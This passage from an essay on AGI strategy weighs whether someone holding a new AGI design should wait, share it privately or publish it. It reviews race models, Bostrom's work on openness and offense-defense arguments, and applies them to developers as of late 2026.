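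Schubert and Garfinkel were writing about social movements, but their argument also raises a problem for anyone who plans to wait indefinitely. As with leaks, small yearly chances add up, so if the chance of taking an irreversible step never falls below some minimum, someone who faces the choice for long enough will almost certainly take it. A group that votes every year until it gets a yes has the same problem.

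Waiting can also close options. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, warns that delay often reduces the benefit of acting and sometimes removes the chance to act. A warning about cheap AGI is more useful while governments are still deciding what to monitor. If someone else publishes the design first, the originator can no longer give safety researchers a head start. The originator may also die without having told anyone, although leaving a sealed copy with a lawyer would deal with that.

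In the example above, waiting is still better unless there is a more than 63% chance that the opportunity disappears during the year and leaves the originator with nothing. If there were less to learn by waiting, a smaller chance would be enough to favour acting now.

MichaelA also points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, because an action's effects may fade. If others would have published the same design three months later, publishing it early does lasting harm only if someone uses those three months to do something irreversible. A mistake is far more serious with a design that others would take twenty years to find, because the effect lasts much longer.

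Before publishing, an originator can take a smaller risk by showing the design to one discreet researcher, which can reveal much of what the originator needs to know. This keeps more options open than publication does and wastes less time than waiting alone. An originator who prefers to wait should write down what they expect to learn and by when. If the date passes and they have learned nothing, they should either find a better way to check the design or stop treating their silence as temporary.

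## Does openness make a race between developers safer?

Even if everyone who held the design agreed to disclose it, the disclosure would reach developers who are already competing to build AGI, and it might change how careful they are. A model from 2013 gives a reason to doubt the hope that rivals who can see each other's work will have less to fear and so take fewer risks.

### A race in which caution costs speed

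*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AGI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AGI first. That AGI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

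A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability mostly decides the race, and a low µ means a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing.

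Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. Team A therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75, and if it wins there is a 25% chance of disaster, however capable team B is.

Now suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and B's is 1.2. A can then raise its safety level only to 0.3 without risking a loss, which gives it a score of 1.2. If A were any more careful, B could win by abandoning its precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%. If B's capability is 0.6 instead, A can raise its safety level to 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Seeing each other's capabilities makes these teams safer when their capabilities are far apart and more dangerous when they are close.

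Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. If neither team knows even its own capability, the chance is zero. Each team then expects to win half the time and gains nothing by lowering its safety level. A 10-point cut would raise its chance of winning by about 5 points, but it would also add 10 points of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway.

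In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the real situation, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AGI would be to build. They concluded that learning more about everyone's capabilities, including one's own, could be an information hazard.

Even in this model, openness about capabilities is sometimes the safer policy. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

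### When luck decides part of the race

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* drops this assumption. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published form of that work, give a team with score *k*₁ the following chance of beating a team with score *k*₂:

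e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 0, both developers are equally likely to win. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when *m* is 6 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

Making capabilities public then has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up. Teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. This second effect is stronger only when small leads nearly decide the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is the most dangerous case when *m* is above about 6. Below that, it is more dangerous for each team to know only its own capability.

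The order changes because luck reduces the temptation to cut corners most for teams that know they are evenly matched. Such a team can win by being slightly less careful than its rival when any lead guarantees victory, but the extra risk isn't worth taking when a slight lead barely improves its odds. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability has less reason to stop cutting corners, because it never learns that the rival is too far behind to win. Teams that don't know even their own capabilities are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own, whatever the value of *m*.

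The value of 6 applies only to those settings, and the difference between the two cases may be small. If any lead guarantees victory and the other settings stay the same, the chance of disaster under the 2013 formulas is about 49% in both cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials couldn't check this, believed they were far behind and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The first Soviet satellite also set off a race, even though it was visible to everyone and showed that the two countries were close. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

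These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because other explanations also fit them. The missile boast is still a useful warning for an originator. Announcing an AGI design without evidence, as MrLight did, gives rivals a reason to hurry and no way to check whether they need to.

The amount of luck in a race can also change. Nobody knows whether an unfamiliar design will work, so a developer that cuts corners on it may gain nothing. After someone shows that it works, the remaining steps are clearer and a small lead is more valuable. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily on a bomb. A convincing demonstration of an AGI design could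 therefore make the race more dangerous even if it revealed nothing about the method.

The 2013 model also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, a team's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to take them. For two teams that don't know their capabilities, with enmity and µ both at 1 and no luck in the race, the chance of disaster is 50% if only the winner's precautions count and 75% if both teams' count equally. A model in which losers can also cause a disaster is closer to what would happen after publication, since people who came second could still build the design.

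In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems helpful in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### Publishing a design changes who is ahead

Both models are about what happens when teams learn how far their rivals have got. A developer that publishes its test scores gives its rivals that information. Publishing a design also changes how far everyone has got, which is a separate question from the one the models address.

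If teams A and B again have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.6, and both teams know this, the chance of disaster is 10%. Then someone publishes a design that is new to B but adds little to what A already has. B's capability rises to 1.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the design had helped both teams equally, the gap between them and the risk would have stayed the same, though AGI would have arrived sooner. If only A had the computers to use it, the gap would have widened and the risk would have fallen.

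So the effect of publication depends on who can use the design. Publishing a design that runs on cheap hardware helps teams that lack computing power, and probably narrows the gaps between developers. If the design needs a huge data centre, publication may help whoever owns the largest one, which would make the race safer in the model but concentrate power.

Publication can also let new teams into the race. The table gives the average chance of disaster in the 2013 model with enmity at 1. Halving µ, the spread of capabilities, from 2 to 1 represents a design that brings unequal teams closer together.

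| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, wide spread | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the spread | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, wide spread | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half the spread | 80% | 83% | 83% |

With two unequal teams that know only their own capabilities, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. Publishing a design that halves the gap between the teams' capabilities raises it to 67%, or to 83% if the design also brings in three more teams. At that point, what the teams know about each other hardly affects the risk. So an argument for reporting progress, even a correct one, doesn't justify publishing a design.

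The absolute numbers depend on the assumptions, and new teams don't always add danger. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so adding a hundred hobbyists who are far behind doesn't change the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

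Openness might also reduce enmity, which the table holds fixed. If publication halved enmity, because developers came to trust each other or expected to share the benefits, the chances of disaster in the bottom row would fall to 60%, 72% and 67%. The risk would still be far higher than with two unequal teams that remain bitter rivals.

### Different kinds of openness

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), looks at openness more broadly than the race models do. He separates several things that a developer might be open about, and reaches different conclusions about their long-term effects:

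| Openness about | Long-term effect |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably makes the final stage of the race more dangerous, though it costs less early on |
| Data | Similar to source code, with added concerns about privacy |
| Safety techniques | Good, unless it reveals too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
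| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good |

In the short term he thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. He was less sure about the effects of a law or custom that forced developers to be open, because they might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from it. A single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time.

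Bostrom's long-term conclusion depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of living people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would end humanity, and Bostrom thought openness about science and code looked worse on that view.

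He worried mainly that it would leave the leading developer unable to pause. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only after the rest of an AGI is running. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to do it, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms may lose its lead to a rival that skips the work. The same problem arises if a safe AGI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead can accept the slower speed for a while, but one in a close race may not be able to.

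These problems apply directly to an originator, because an AGI design is highly consequential science. The first problem is especially serious for a new design, because existing safety methods may not fit it and nobody can finish adapting them until there is a system to study.

Bostrom also argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. It may also let outsiders help more with safety than with capability, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He doubted, though, that having many AGIs keep each other in check would make the world safe. If their builders all started from the same published code, the systems might all have the same flaw. This weakens Goertzel and Pitt's hope for a community of AGIs, at least if its members come from one design.

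Openness can also help a small group to win. Suppose an AGI needs three more ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within some period. A group of ten, working at the same rate per person, has a 65% chance of finding each. The group finds all three 28% of the time and the lone researcher 0.1% of the time. If other people publish two of the ideas, the group's chance of success rises to 65% and the lone researcher's to 10%. This reduces the group's advantage from about 275 times the lone researcher's chance to 6.5 times. An originator who publishes most of a design may therefore enable a lone researcher to finish it, unless the last step needs more computing power than one person can get.

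Developers could perhaps be open now and become secretive when AGI is close, since today's results will have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can become secretive later hasn't really promised to share AGI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. The plan also doesn't suit someone with a finished design, because AGI may already be close.

### Attackers and defenders

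The race models leave out people who would misuse a design on purpose. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing research helps such people more than it helps those trying to stop them. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a language model whose largest versions OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because of possible misuse. Critics used arguments from computer security to call for its release. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that withholding it was futile.

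Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other. Then they ask whether attackers could use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without further skill and equipment. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply an idea but not to discover it.

For an AGI design, the zone may contain a few organisations with data centres or thousands of ordinary programmers, depending on how much computing power the design needs. Coding agents enlarge the zone by helping more people apply the design, but they may also shrink it if they help people find the design for themselves.

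Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the danger, if more people start working on a solution, if a solution exists, and if it can spread cheaply. Publishing a software flaw often meets these conditions, because the vendor can patch it. Publishing other discoveries meets fewer of them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

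An AGI design does well on the first two tests if it is new and safety researchers believe it might work. It does badly on the others because a safe version may not exist, and careless builders could ignore one that did. By these criteria, publishing the design would probably help attackers more than defenders. Publishing a safety technique that also works on existing systems would probably help defenders.

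Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, though they thought their framework was also relevant to accidents. Unlike an attacker, a careless builder doesn't want a disaster, so a clear warning might stop them. This is a reason to publish evidence that a kind of design is dangerous, if the evidence doesn't explain how to build it.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, instead of reasoning, as they often do, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten publish, even though they might all have preferred silence. This is a good rule for a field whose members can influence each other, but it works less well for a lone originator, whose silence may influence nobody. If a reckless company really is about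 to publish the same design, ignoring that won't delay publication.

### How well the models fit late 2026

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Developers now vary much more in openness, from DeepSeek, which published R1's weights and training method, to SSI, which has been silent for two years.

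Developers that sell their models reveal a lot about what those models can do, because anyone can test them. Outsiders know much less about the models that companies use internally, so knowledge of capabilities is partly public and partly private. The situation is no longer close to the safest case in the 2013 model of the race, because a company that has trained and tested many systems knows a lot about its own capability.

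The leading developers also seem close together. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the main closed developers are probably closer to each other than that. A developer with so small a lead would probably lose it by spending six extra months on safety work. In the race models, public news of capabilities also does the most harm when developers are close together, provided that small leads are decisive.

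It is much harder to judge how much a small lead would matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a technology improves on an existing one, and less when researchers have to search widely for ideas that work. This suggests that a small lead should matter more in making language models larger than in developing a new kind of AGI. So far, though, rivals have caught up within months when a developer came first with a better language model, while an AGI that could speed up its own development might make the same short lead permanent.

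In their forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading laboratories published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the 2013 model wouldn't predict. They took this as a sign that luck matters. The developers may also have disliked each other less than the model assumes, or feared for their reputations. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, so caution doesn't always slow a developer down. OpenAI also gave up time in a close race when it paused in September 2026.

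The least realistic assumption is that the race ends once one developer wins. When several companies reach the same level within months of each other, the second and third systems can also cause a disaster. Publishing a new design would probably increase the number of such systems.

In the models, giving the design only to the developer already in front makes disaster less likely, though many supporters of openness would dislike this kind of disclosure. If A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2, and the design raises A's to 2.1, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.9 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 10%. But this works only if the leader uses its larger lead to work on safety, and it leaves a single company with enormous power. The originator also has to know which company is in front. With the leaders this close and their best systems hidden, the originator could easily choose the second-placed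 company by mistake and bring the two level.
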